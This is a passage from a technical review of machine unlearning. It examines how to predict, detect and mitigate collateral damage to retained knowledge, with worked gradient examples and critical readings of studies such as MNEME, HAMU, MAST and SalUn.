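Such a network suits the six-step procedure well because a researcher could read the overlap between clauses directly from the weights, calculate K, unlearn one clause and measure how often the network still detects each of the others. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, by Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, comes closest to this experiment but has a different aim. They tuned gradient ascent so that the network detected no examples of the target clause and as many examples of the other clauses as possible, settling on 70 steps at a learning rate of 0.005. This tuning avoids the damage that a vulnerability score should predict. They also averaged detection over the other clauses, so their results can't show which of those clauses were damaged most.

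Their tables measure persistence and recovery. Ascent barely changed the direction of the weights, with an average cosine distance of at most 0.002. The researchers then retrained the network on different data for up to 60 steps and counted the target as recovered once the network detected it 80% of the time. The table gives the median number of steps among successful runs, with the share of failed runs in brackets.

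| Retraining data | Clauses with separate inputs | Clauses with some shared inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Target clause only | 7 (0%) | 6 (0%) |
| All clauses | 9 (0%) | 8 (0%) |
| Other clauses only | 37 (54%) | 25 (17%) |

In the bottom row, training on other clauses alone brought the target back in 46% of runs when the clauses had separate inputs, and in 83% when some inputs were shared. K has the same value in both directions, so if lowering the loss on another clause helps the target, raising the loss on the target should harm that clause, at least for a small step from the same weights. The recovery results therefore suggest that shared inputs increase interference, as the formula implies. They are only indirect evidence about vulnerability, because the retraining started from the unlearned network and not the original one.

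Kodama and colleagues also found that when they retrained on unrelated clauses during recovery, on average at least 98% of the movement in the target's weights was along the line that ascent had followed. Random drift would not produce such close alignment, so the clauses must still have been linked through the network's original encoding.

No later version of the paper or follow-up appears to measure the damage clause by clause. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) uses the framework to study training, not unlearning. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) suggests a useful experiment. It doubled the number of neurons in a network without increasing the number of non-zero weights. The original network had clear codes for only four of its clauses, while the wider one had them for all. If shared neurons cause collateral damage, unlearning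 one clause should harm the others less in the wider network.

### How far researchers have tested the rankings

Dolgova and Stich carried out almost every step of the procedure on image classifiers. They scored each photograph by the cosine similarity between its activations in the original network and the average activations of the deleted photographs. After gradient ascent, damage was greatest in the groups of photographs with the highest scores, both in the training set and among new photographs.

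The researchers report group averages rather than a rank correlation, and the concepts at risk were mostly individual photographs. When they deleted couches, the highest-scoring photographs were probably other couches, which they could have identified from the class labels without using activations. Their MNIST experiment is closer to a ranking of concepts because it compares whole classes of digits, but deleting one digit leaves only nine classes to rank.

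The evidence from language models is less complete. *GONE* compared similar and dissimilar facts without measuring the change in probability, and it offers a mathematical bound to explain why similar facts did worse. As written, the bound grows with the distance between two representations, so it allows more drift for distant facts than for close ones and can't explain that result.

The highest rank correlations come from model editing, which replaces one stored fact with another. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called CLaRE, the cosine similarity between the activations for two facts in one middle layer. The activations are recorded at the last token of each fact's subject. The layer is chosen by causal tracing, which swaps or removes activations to find which layers are important for recalling a fact. CLaRE uses the last of those layers.

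They drew 1,000 pairs from a collection of 11,427 facts, each consisting of a fact to edit and a control fact that should stay the same. They tested five editing methods on three models. After each edit, they measured how much the log-probability of the control fact's original answer had changed, in either direction, and how much the model's output logits had. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the five methods.

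| Model | Change in answer probability, GradSim / CLaRE | Change in logits, GradSim / CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.53–0.56 / 0.75–0.82 | 0.54–0.56 / 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 / 0.80–0.85 | 0.63–0.69 / 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 0.31–0.47 / 0.70–0.80 | 0.39–0.47 / 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE did better in every comparison, and it ran 2.74 times as fast with much less memory. The better results are surprising because CLaRE uses only activations, whereas gradients reflect both activations and error signals. This may be partly because of how Baser and colleagues measured change. If two facts have a gradient cosine of −0.9, an update that harms one should greatly improve the other. Their measure counts this as a large change, but GradSim gives the pair one of its lowest scores. GradSim also ignores the lengths of the gradients.

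The editing methods may also favour CLaRE. They are designed to change how certain middle layers respond to a particular subject's activations, and CLaRE uses activations from the same part of the model. An edit is likely to partly affect other facts with similar activations. Gradient ascent can alter every layer and follows the gradient of the whole loss, so CLaRE's advantage may not carry over.

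The correlations may also be higher than an engineer would see in practice. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of logit changes under AlphaEdit, one of the five editing methods, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. They also calculated each correlation across pairs with different edited facts, so the results don't show how well CLaRE ranks the control facts for a single edit.

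Activations also predicted forgetting when researchers taught models new facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared four kinds of names for the subjects of the new facts. With 10,000 new facts, the kinds whose activations in the original model overlapped more with those of existing facts always caused more forgetting. Four items would line up this way by chance one time in 24, so this is modest evidence. Random identifier codes overlapped least with real subjects and caused no more than four percentage points of forgetting, even with a million new facts. However, the experiment ranked types of training data, not existing facts by their risk of being forgotten.

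Under the paper's explanation, forgetting should increase with the total overlap between a stored fact and the new ones, and decrease with the model's margin, which is how far the right answer leads its nearest competitor. Two concepts with the same overlap could therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy. A score that combined overlap with margin might predict wrong answers better than overlap alone, and an engineer could measure both before unlearning.

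Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, used gradient ascent on language models, with a penalty for changing predictions on retained text. They studied facts about Harry Potter and United States senators in four models. Their entanglement score comes from a graph of names that appear together in the source texts, so it describes the text and not the model's internals. Before unlearning, the models recalled facts with higher scores more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After unlearning, the correlations were negative for every model and both subjects, between −0.14 and −0.25.

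Shah and colleagues think ascent harms highly connected facts most because it repeatedly changes the weights they share with other facts in the forget set. This would support ranking by overlap, but the correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. The facts also belonged to the subject the models were supposed to forget, so the drop in recall was intended, not collateral damage.

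Their attempt to show causation is hard to interpret. They rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score while keeping the question the same, mainly by changing which people or things the prompt named. After ascent, raising the scores of low-scoring prompts reduced recall from 0.13 to 0.04, and lowering the scores of high-scoring prompts increased it from 0.37 to 0.62. Both changes are in the predicted direction. But before the rewriting, recall was higher for the high-scoring prompts (0.37) than for the low-scoring ones (0.13). This contradicts the negative correlation the experiment was meant to explain.

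General fragility could partly explain the success of any of these scores. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that unlearning one forget set caused forgetting in another for only some scientific papers. The pattern was similar for all six combinations of algorithm and forget set, and the study concludes that susceptibility belongs to the papers themselves. But it bases this on the number of papers affected, which could stay the same even if different papers were affected each time. Still, neither Dolgova and Stich nor Baser and colleagues compared their scores with a fragility baseline.

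The gradient ascent runs that Su and colleagues completed on Llama and Qwen may already provide the data for a direct test. Without further unlearning, anyone with their passages and measurements could run the passages through the original models, compute gradient products and activation similarities, and compare them with centroid distance and average fragility on the same pairs. The comparison would also show whether internal scores can explain why the same forget sets caused different damage in the two models.

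## How prediction differs from detection and mitigation

Suppose an engineer worries that unlearning virology will damage a model's knowledge of medicine. Prediction means using the original model to estimate the damage before the update, detection means measuring it afterward, and mitigation means changing the update to reduce it. Papers sometimes use "predict" loosely to include detection, but each task needs different inputs and a different test.

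| Task | What it needs | What it changes | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The original model, the forget set and a list of concepts | Nothing | Compare the ranking with the damage measured later |
| Detection | The model before and after unlearning | Nothing | Count the damage it finds, the damage it misses and its false alarms |
| Mitigation | The planned update or the damaged model, usually with retain data | The update, or the weights afterwards | Compare the damage with and without it at the same level of forgetting |

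A method counts as prediction if it can estimate the damage before any weights change. Su and colleagues' predictor qualifies because, although it learned from earlier unlearning runs, it needs only the passages in a new forget set. Dolgova and Stich's single trial step is not prediction in this sense, because it measures damage on a copy of the model that has already changed. An engineer could still use the result to forecast the damage from a longer run.

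### MNEME

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for "predicting" the side effects of unlearning and fine-tuning. MNEME needs the altered model, so it is a detection tool. It doesn't need the forget set, so it would suit an outside auditor who has the weights from before and after the change but not the data behind it.

MNEME works in five steps:

1. Run about 200 million tokens of general text through both models and record their activations at layer 14.
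2. Train a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder with one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each model. Every feature then has two directions, one per model.
3. Compare the two directions. If a feature's direction is long in the original model and short in the unlearned one, the feature has weakened.
4. Have a language model read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and describe what they have in common.
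5. Reduce each description to a label such as "chemistry", and match the labels to subjects in MMLU.

The researchers tested five models. Three of them (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, had learned to write insecure code, which can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated prompts. The fifth, Llama-2-7B-Chat, had been trained on either ten examples that encourage total obedience or an ordinary set of instructions. None of the results concern gradient ascent.

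The headline result is an accuracy of up to 95% on unlearning. The paper defines accuracy as:

accuracy = degraded MMLU subjects that MNEME flagged / all degraded MMLU subjects

This is usually called recall. False alarms don't lower it, so a tool that flagged every subject would score 100%. The paper gives no count of false alarms for the unlearning experiments. The individual figures are also uncertain. The text gives 96% for the smallest model, 98% for Zephyr and 92% for the largest, which average 95%, but the bar chart shows 88% for Zephyr. In the insecure-code experiment, the paper lists an accuracy of 92.2% and a recall of 63.0%, although the paper's formula would make the two equal.

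One of the baselines is a real prediction, because it could have been made before any unlearning. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o name subjects that seemed related to the unlearned one. Its guesses included between 41% and 47% of the degraded subjects, no better than the 47% from choosing subjects at random. This comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the guesses were false alarms. If GPT-4o named only a few subjects and most of those had degraded, its list would still have been more useful than a random one.

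The MMLU scores themselves are informative about collateral damage. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning for two of the models.

| Subject | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | Zephyr-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 74.6 → 25.7 | 64.7 → 55.5 |
| Virology | 51.8 → 28.3 | 53.0 → 25.9 |
| College biology | 73.6 → 67.4 | 68.8 → 63.2 |
| College chemistry | 45.0 → 39.0 | 49.0 → 45.0 |

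Professional medicine lost 49 points in one model and nine in the other. A ranking based only on the texts could not have predicted this difference. Surprisingly, professional law lost seven points in Llama, slightly more than college biology. Some of the variation may come from the targets, because Kassem and colleagues describe the unlearned material as biology in one place and as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in another.

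Running MMLU before and after unlearning would also have revealed these losses. MNEME would be more valuable for subjects that no benchmark covers, but the researchers had nothing to check it against for those subjects.

The abstract of the July 2025 preprint also claims that retraining on text that strongly activates the affected features can partly reverse the side effects, which would be a form of mitigation. However, the body of the preprint reports no such experiment, and the version published that November drops the claim from its abstract. MNEME therefore provides no evidence that such retraining works.

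### An automated audit of what models write

MNEME looks for changes in activations, while *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in written answers. Its audit sorts a large bank of prompts into topics and has the original and altered models answer the same prompts. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one sentence describing how the altered model differs.

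Such sentences are easy to produce and often wrong, so the audit tests each one on new prompts. Another language model is given the sentence and a single answer, without being told which model wrote the answer, and scores how well the answer fits the description of each model. The audit keeps the sentence only if the scores differ between the two models by more than chance would explain. It also corrects for the number of sentences tested, to limit false discoveries to about 5% of the sentences it keeps.

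To check the audit, the researchers instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona, and repeated this for 36 personas. On average, 34.6 of 35 topics unrelated to the persona produced a sentence that passed the test. About 65% of the topics produced a sentence that described the persona, and every run had at least one. Given one answer from each model, the scores would order them correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

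Real changes to a model's weights were harder to identify. The researchers audited a model trained to imitate another's reasoning, one with edited facts, and one that had undergone unlearning. On prompts about personality, an average of 108 of 135 sentences passed for the reasoning model and 41 for the edited one. On prompts designed to elicit stereotypes, about 25 of 50 passed for the reasoning model and 37 for the edited one. The number of confirmed differences therefore depends on both the prompts and how much the model has changed.

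Because the audit depends on its prompts, it can miss collateral damage. The third prompt bank covers common misconceptions, and none of the three is a broad test of knowledge, so the audit could easily miss a gap in organic chemistry. Pope and colleagues count it as a strength that the audit reports nothing when the prompts don't touch the affected behaviour. But an engineer who gets no finding can't tell whether the model is undamaged or nobody tested the right subject. A vulnerability score could help by suggesting which subjects the prompts should cover.

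### One gradient product, two uses

Mitigation often uses the same numbers as prediction. For example, an engineer could use the gradient inner product g_f · g_c to rank concepts by predicted damage without changing the update, or to remove the part of the update that causes the harm.

In the two-weight example from earlier, one ascent step along the forget gradient (3, 4) moves the weights by (0.3, 0.4). Concept A, with gradient (2, 1) and an inner product of 10, comes first in the ranking. To protect A, subtract from the forget gradient its component along A's gradient:

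(3, 4) − (10/5) × (2, 1) = (−1, 2)

The 5 is the squared length of A's gradient. The new direction is perpendicular to that gradient, so it leaves the loss on A unchanged. But it raises the forget loss only a fifth as fast, so the weights must move by (−0.5, 1.0) to match the forgetting from the original step. The table compares the two updates, which both raise the forget loss by 2.5 to first order.

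| Concept | Change in loss, plain ascent | Change in loss, protecting A |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 0 |
| B | +0.32 | +2.0 |
| C | −0.4 | −1.0 |

Protecting A makes the damage to B more than six times as large. This happens because B's loss curves upward along the second weight, and the protected update moves that weight two and a half times as far as the unprotected update does.

### Retain-set penalties

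The most common mitigation is a retain-set penalty. GradDiff, for example, adds the training loss on retain data. Other methods penalise any difference between the current and original models' predictions. In both cases, the penalty counteracts the ascent, and its weight determines how much forgetting the engineer gives up.

If the retain penalty has too much weight, the model may forget almost nothing. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, tried to make a small mathematics model worse at three kinds of problem. With a retain penalty and a strength that preserved the model's other skills, its score on the target problems fell only from 45 to 44 out of 150. A penalty can also protect the retain questions without protecting the subject they represent, as happened in the Challenger experiment.

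### Disruption Masking

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, object that retain penalties let the damage happen and are meant to repair it afterward. They argue that a trained model's weights are already close to their best values and that restoring them takes compute. Their alternative, Disruption Masking, updates a weight only if the unlearning step would move it in the same direction as training on the retain set would. In the paper's notation, the unlearning and retain gradients must have the same sign, because the unlearning gradient already includes the reversal that turns descent into ascent.

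Suppose the retain gradient is (4, −1). Training on the retain set would lower the first weight and raise the second, while ascent with a forget gradient of (3, 4) would raise both. Disruption Masking therefore blocks the change to the first weight and raises the second by 0.4. To first order, this lowers the retain loss by 0.4 and raises the forget loss by 1.6. The full step would have raised the retain loss by 0.8 and the forget loss by 2.5.

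But the retain gradient is an average. It could come from one concept with gradient (2, 3) and another with gradient (6, −5). The masked step would then raise the loss on the first concept by 1.2 and lower it on the second by 2.0, so the average loss would fall even though the first concept got worse.

MUDMAN combines the mask with two other techniques. It computes the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model that has been relearning the target, and it rescales that gradient to a constant length. It also replaces the retain gradient from a single batch with a running average, whose sign is more reliable. The researchers tested it on models with 14 million, 135 million and about one billion weights, with either Python programming or molecular biology as the target.

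Sondej and colleagues report a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method designed to resist relearning. Removing the mask hurt MUDMAN's performance more than removing either of the other techniques. But the 40% measures how much forgetting survived an attempt to teach the target back, subject to a limit on general harm, and not how much collateral damage the mask prevented. For biology, the limit was a fall of one percentage point on MMLU, with every question about biology and health removed. Damage to the subjects closest to the target therefore didn't count toward the limit.

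### Filtering shared directions

CIR and RepSelect, two later methods from some of the same researchers, filter directions instead of individual weights. Because unlearning changes broad representations, such as those behind the overlap between the Paris and Madrid facts, both methods remove the strongest shared directions from the activations and error signals before multiplying the two to get the gradient. The update then changes a layer's response mainly along narrower directions.

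Suppose the target's activations are (3, 1), where the first number represents biology in general and the second a particular virus. Filtering out the first direction leaves (0, 1), so a concept with activations (2, 0) is unaffected at that layer. But the target's response now changes only a tenth as much per step, because 3² + 1² = 10 has become 1. To forget as much as before, the engineer has to move the weights ten times as far along the virus direction. If the error signals are the same, another concept with activations (0, 1) then changes as much as the target does, up from 10% as much before filtering.

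Filtering reduces broad damage, as the comparison of RepSelect with and without its filter showed. But that comparison limited only changes to Wikipedia predictions. This is a poor test of the remaining risk, because the concepts most exposed after filtering would be specialised ones that seldom appear in general text.

### The least harm that a step can do

*How Hard Can It Be?* uses the gradient product to calculate the smallest amount of damage that any step could cause. The method, called HAMU, requires each step to raise the forget loss by at least Q while moving the weights no further than a distance R. Among the steps that qualify, it chooses the one that does least harm to the retain set. If g_r is the retain gradient and κ = g_r · g_f, the smallest possible change in the retain loss is:

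κQ/‖g_f‖² − ‖g_⊥‖ × √(R² − Q²/‖g_f‖²)

Here g_⊥ is the part of the retain gradient perpendicular to the forget gradient. The left-hand term is the harm from the forgetting itself, and the right-hand term is how much of that harm the step can offset by also moving in a direction that helps the retain set. The formula doesn't apply when κ is negative enough, because ordinary training on the retain set already causes enough forgetting.

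If concept A is the whole retain set, κ is 10 and the perpendicular part of A's gradient has length 1. Let Q be 2.5, the amount that plain ascent achieves in one step. If R is 0.5, plain ascent is the only qualifying step, and the loss on A must rise by 1.0. Raising R to 1.0 reduces the minimum rise to 0.13. The minimum reaches zero when R is about 1.12, with the step (−0.5, 1.0), which also protected A in the table above. Whether the harm to A is avoidable therefore depends on how far the engineer is willing to move the weights.

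The paper tested how κ changes with the data on an image classifier for CIFAR-10. The forget set began as photographs of a single class, and the researchers replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of them with a mixture that also appeared in the retain set. The estimated κ rose with the share replaced, with a correlation of at least 0.986. As κ rose, it became harder for every unlearning method to forget the target while preserving other performance. At 75%, only HAMU could usefully improve either forgetting or preservation without worsening the other. At 100%, even the version of HAMU that guarantees forgetting damaged performance on the retain set.

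The experiment on text had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers used a Llama-2 model and a version of TOFU in which the retain set could include paraphrases of the forgotten facts. Including the paraphrases raised the average κ by about half, from 0.00040 to 0.00061. Only HAMU and GradDiff improved both forgetting and retain performance, and HAMU improved them more.

HAMU can also stop a run once the formula predicts that further harm is unavoidable. In the image experiments, κ tended to rise as unlearning continued, so a run that began safely could reach this point later. But the formula is a first-order approximation. One version of HAMU was supposed to improve the retain loss at every step, yet on the text task it made that loss slightly worse until the researchers lowered the learning rate.

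Computing κ separately for medicine, chemistry and law would give the vulnerability score described earlier. HAMU uses only the average over the retain set because its purpose is to choose a step.

### Ranking weights instead of concepts

Some methods rank parts of the model and update only the highest-ranked ones. These rankings serve a different purpose from rankings of vulnerable concepts. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each of two weight matrices contributes to the rise in loss for two concepts.

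| Concept | Contribution of matrix 1 | Contribution of matrix 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Cooking | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Both concepts | +5 | −2 | +3 |

The row totals show that cooking is the more vulnerable concept, and the column totals show that matrix 1 does more harm. Freezing matrix 1 would help both concepts, but someone who knew only the column totals would have no reason to check cooking afterwards.

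Zhou and colleagues rank weight matrices in their method, MAST. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in two stages, first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The aim was to weaken the reasoning gained in the second stage, using problems on counting and probability, geometry and number theory as the forget set. For each matrix in the model's attention layers, they calculated:

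score = ρ × log(1 + ‖Δ‖²) × (1 + |c|)

Δ is the change that reinforcement learning made to the matrix, and ‖Δ‖² is its squared size. ρ is the share of this change that lies outside the matrix's main original directions, and c is the cosine similarity between Δ and the forget gradient. MAST runs ordinary gradient ascent on the 96 highest-scoring of 112 matrices and freezes everything else. The table shows how many problems the model solved after 50 steps. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

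| Update | Target problems (of 150) | Other MATH problems (of 200) | GSM8K (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| All weights | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| MAST | 37 | 76 | 190 |
| MAST, double learning rate | 28 | 71 | 182 |

MAST did little collateral damage at the standard learning rate, but the model also forgot only eight target problems, compared with 23 for the full update. The last row is a fairer comparison because the model forgot 17 target problems with MAST. It lost six problems on each of the other tests, while the full update lost 21 and 16 on those tests. The match is even closer for a second model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose target score fell from 41 to 32 with MAST and to 33 with a full update at a lower learning rate. Its GSM8K score rose from 171 to 176 with MAST but fell to 143 with the full update. However, after MAST this model could no longer solve 17 of the 74 other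 MATH problems it had solved before.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the ranking. When the researchers chose 96 attention matrices at random, the first model solved 182 to 186 GSM8K problems at a similar level of forgetting, compared with 190 for MAST. The paper's estimate of MAST's advantage is 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.6. Any random set shares at least 80 matrices with MAST's, since each leaves out only 16. Most of the difference between MAST and the full update may therefore come from freezing the rest of the network, or from forgetting less.

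The score may also measure little more than how much each matrix changed in reinforcement learning. This would be the case if individual matrices are close to the averages, which were 0.9998 for ρ and about 0.005 for c. Because the score sums over every entry, it tends to be higher for larger matrices, and the key and value matrices that MAST excluded are much smaller in this model than the query and output matrices, all of which it kept. Updating the 64 lowest-ranked matrices caused almost no forgetting, which supports the ranking but doesn't establish why it works.

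### Testing weight selection against chance

SalUn, introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to individual weights, restricting unlearning to those with the largest forget gradients. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether the choice of weights matters. They made image classifiers forget one class at a time by training them on random wrong labels for that class while training normally on the others. The runs differed only in which weights they updated: those SalUn selected, an equal number chosen at random, or all the weights in the model.

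All the approaches reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with three runs per class. The researchers then checked whether the class was still recognisable inside the network. They averaged the activations from five photographs of the class and measured how often the activations from other photographs of it were closer to this average than to the averages for the remaining classes.

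| Model | Forgotten class recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| SalUn's weights | 93.2 |
| Random weights | 93.9 |
| All weights | 93.6 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 |

The differences among the first three rows were well within the five-point margin the researchers had set for equivalence. On CIFAR-100, which has more similar classes, this measure varied too much to support a conclusion. Training a simple classifier on the activations gave a steadier test, which again showed no meaningful difference.

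Habbati and colleagues trace the result to the gradients. In CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared norm of the forget gradient was in the final layers before any selection, so every approach changed the same part of the network. The weights SalUn selected also depended little on the class. Those selected for two different classes had an overlap of 0.397, where random selections would average 0.333 and identical ones would score 1. The overlap with weights selected from the retain set was almost the same, at 0.395.

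These results challenge the idea that SalUn forgets well because it finds the right weights. The experiment measured how much of the forgotten class remained, so it doesn't show whether SalUn protects other classes better than a random selection would. MAST's comparison with random selection measured damage elsewhere and found a small benefit. The two findings are compatible, and both show why a method that selects weights should be compared with a random selection of the same size.

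### Knowing the risk and reducing it

A correct forecast may not offer any way to prevent the damage. If the gradients for virology and medicine point in the same direction, every small step that raises one loss also raises the other, whichever weights it changes. The forecast is still useful because the engineer can narrow the forget set, accept the damage, or abandon the update. These are decisions about whether and what to unlearn, and a better algorithm wouldn't remove the need for them.

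Mitigation can also succeed without identifying the concepts that remain at risk. A full update and MAST both left the first mathematics model within half a percentage point of its original MMLU score, so an engineer who relied on MMLU would have seen no difference between them. Yet the model solved 21 fewer of the other MATH problems after the full update. Similarly, a retain penalty or a sign mask can hold the average loss steady while individual concepts get much worse, so detection is still necessary after mitigation.

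The most natural way to combine prediction with mitigation is to add the top-ranked concepts to the retain set, but this changes the outcome that the ranking was supposed to predict. In the two-weight example, the correct order of damage for one step of plain ascent is A, B, C. If the engineer acts on this forecast and protects A, the order becomes B, A, C, and the Spearman correlation between the forecast and the result drops from 1 to 0.5. The forecast is still correct for plain ascent, which the engineer decided not to run.

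To test a prediction about plain gradient ascent, an engineer has to run plain gradient ascent on a separate copy of the model with the same forget set. The engineer could also forecast the protected run by including its retain term in the planned update, but that new prediction would need its own test.

Testing whether the forecast helped to choose good retain data would take two more copies of the model. One would be protected with retain data for the concepts ranked highest, and the other with the same amount of retain data chosen at random. If both were equally damaged at the same level of forgetting, the ranking would have added nothing to the mitigation, however well it had predicted the damage in the plain run.
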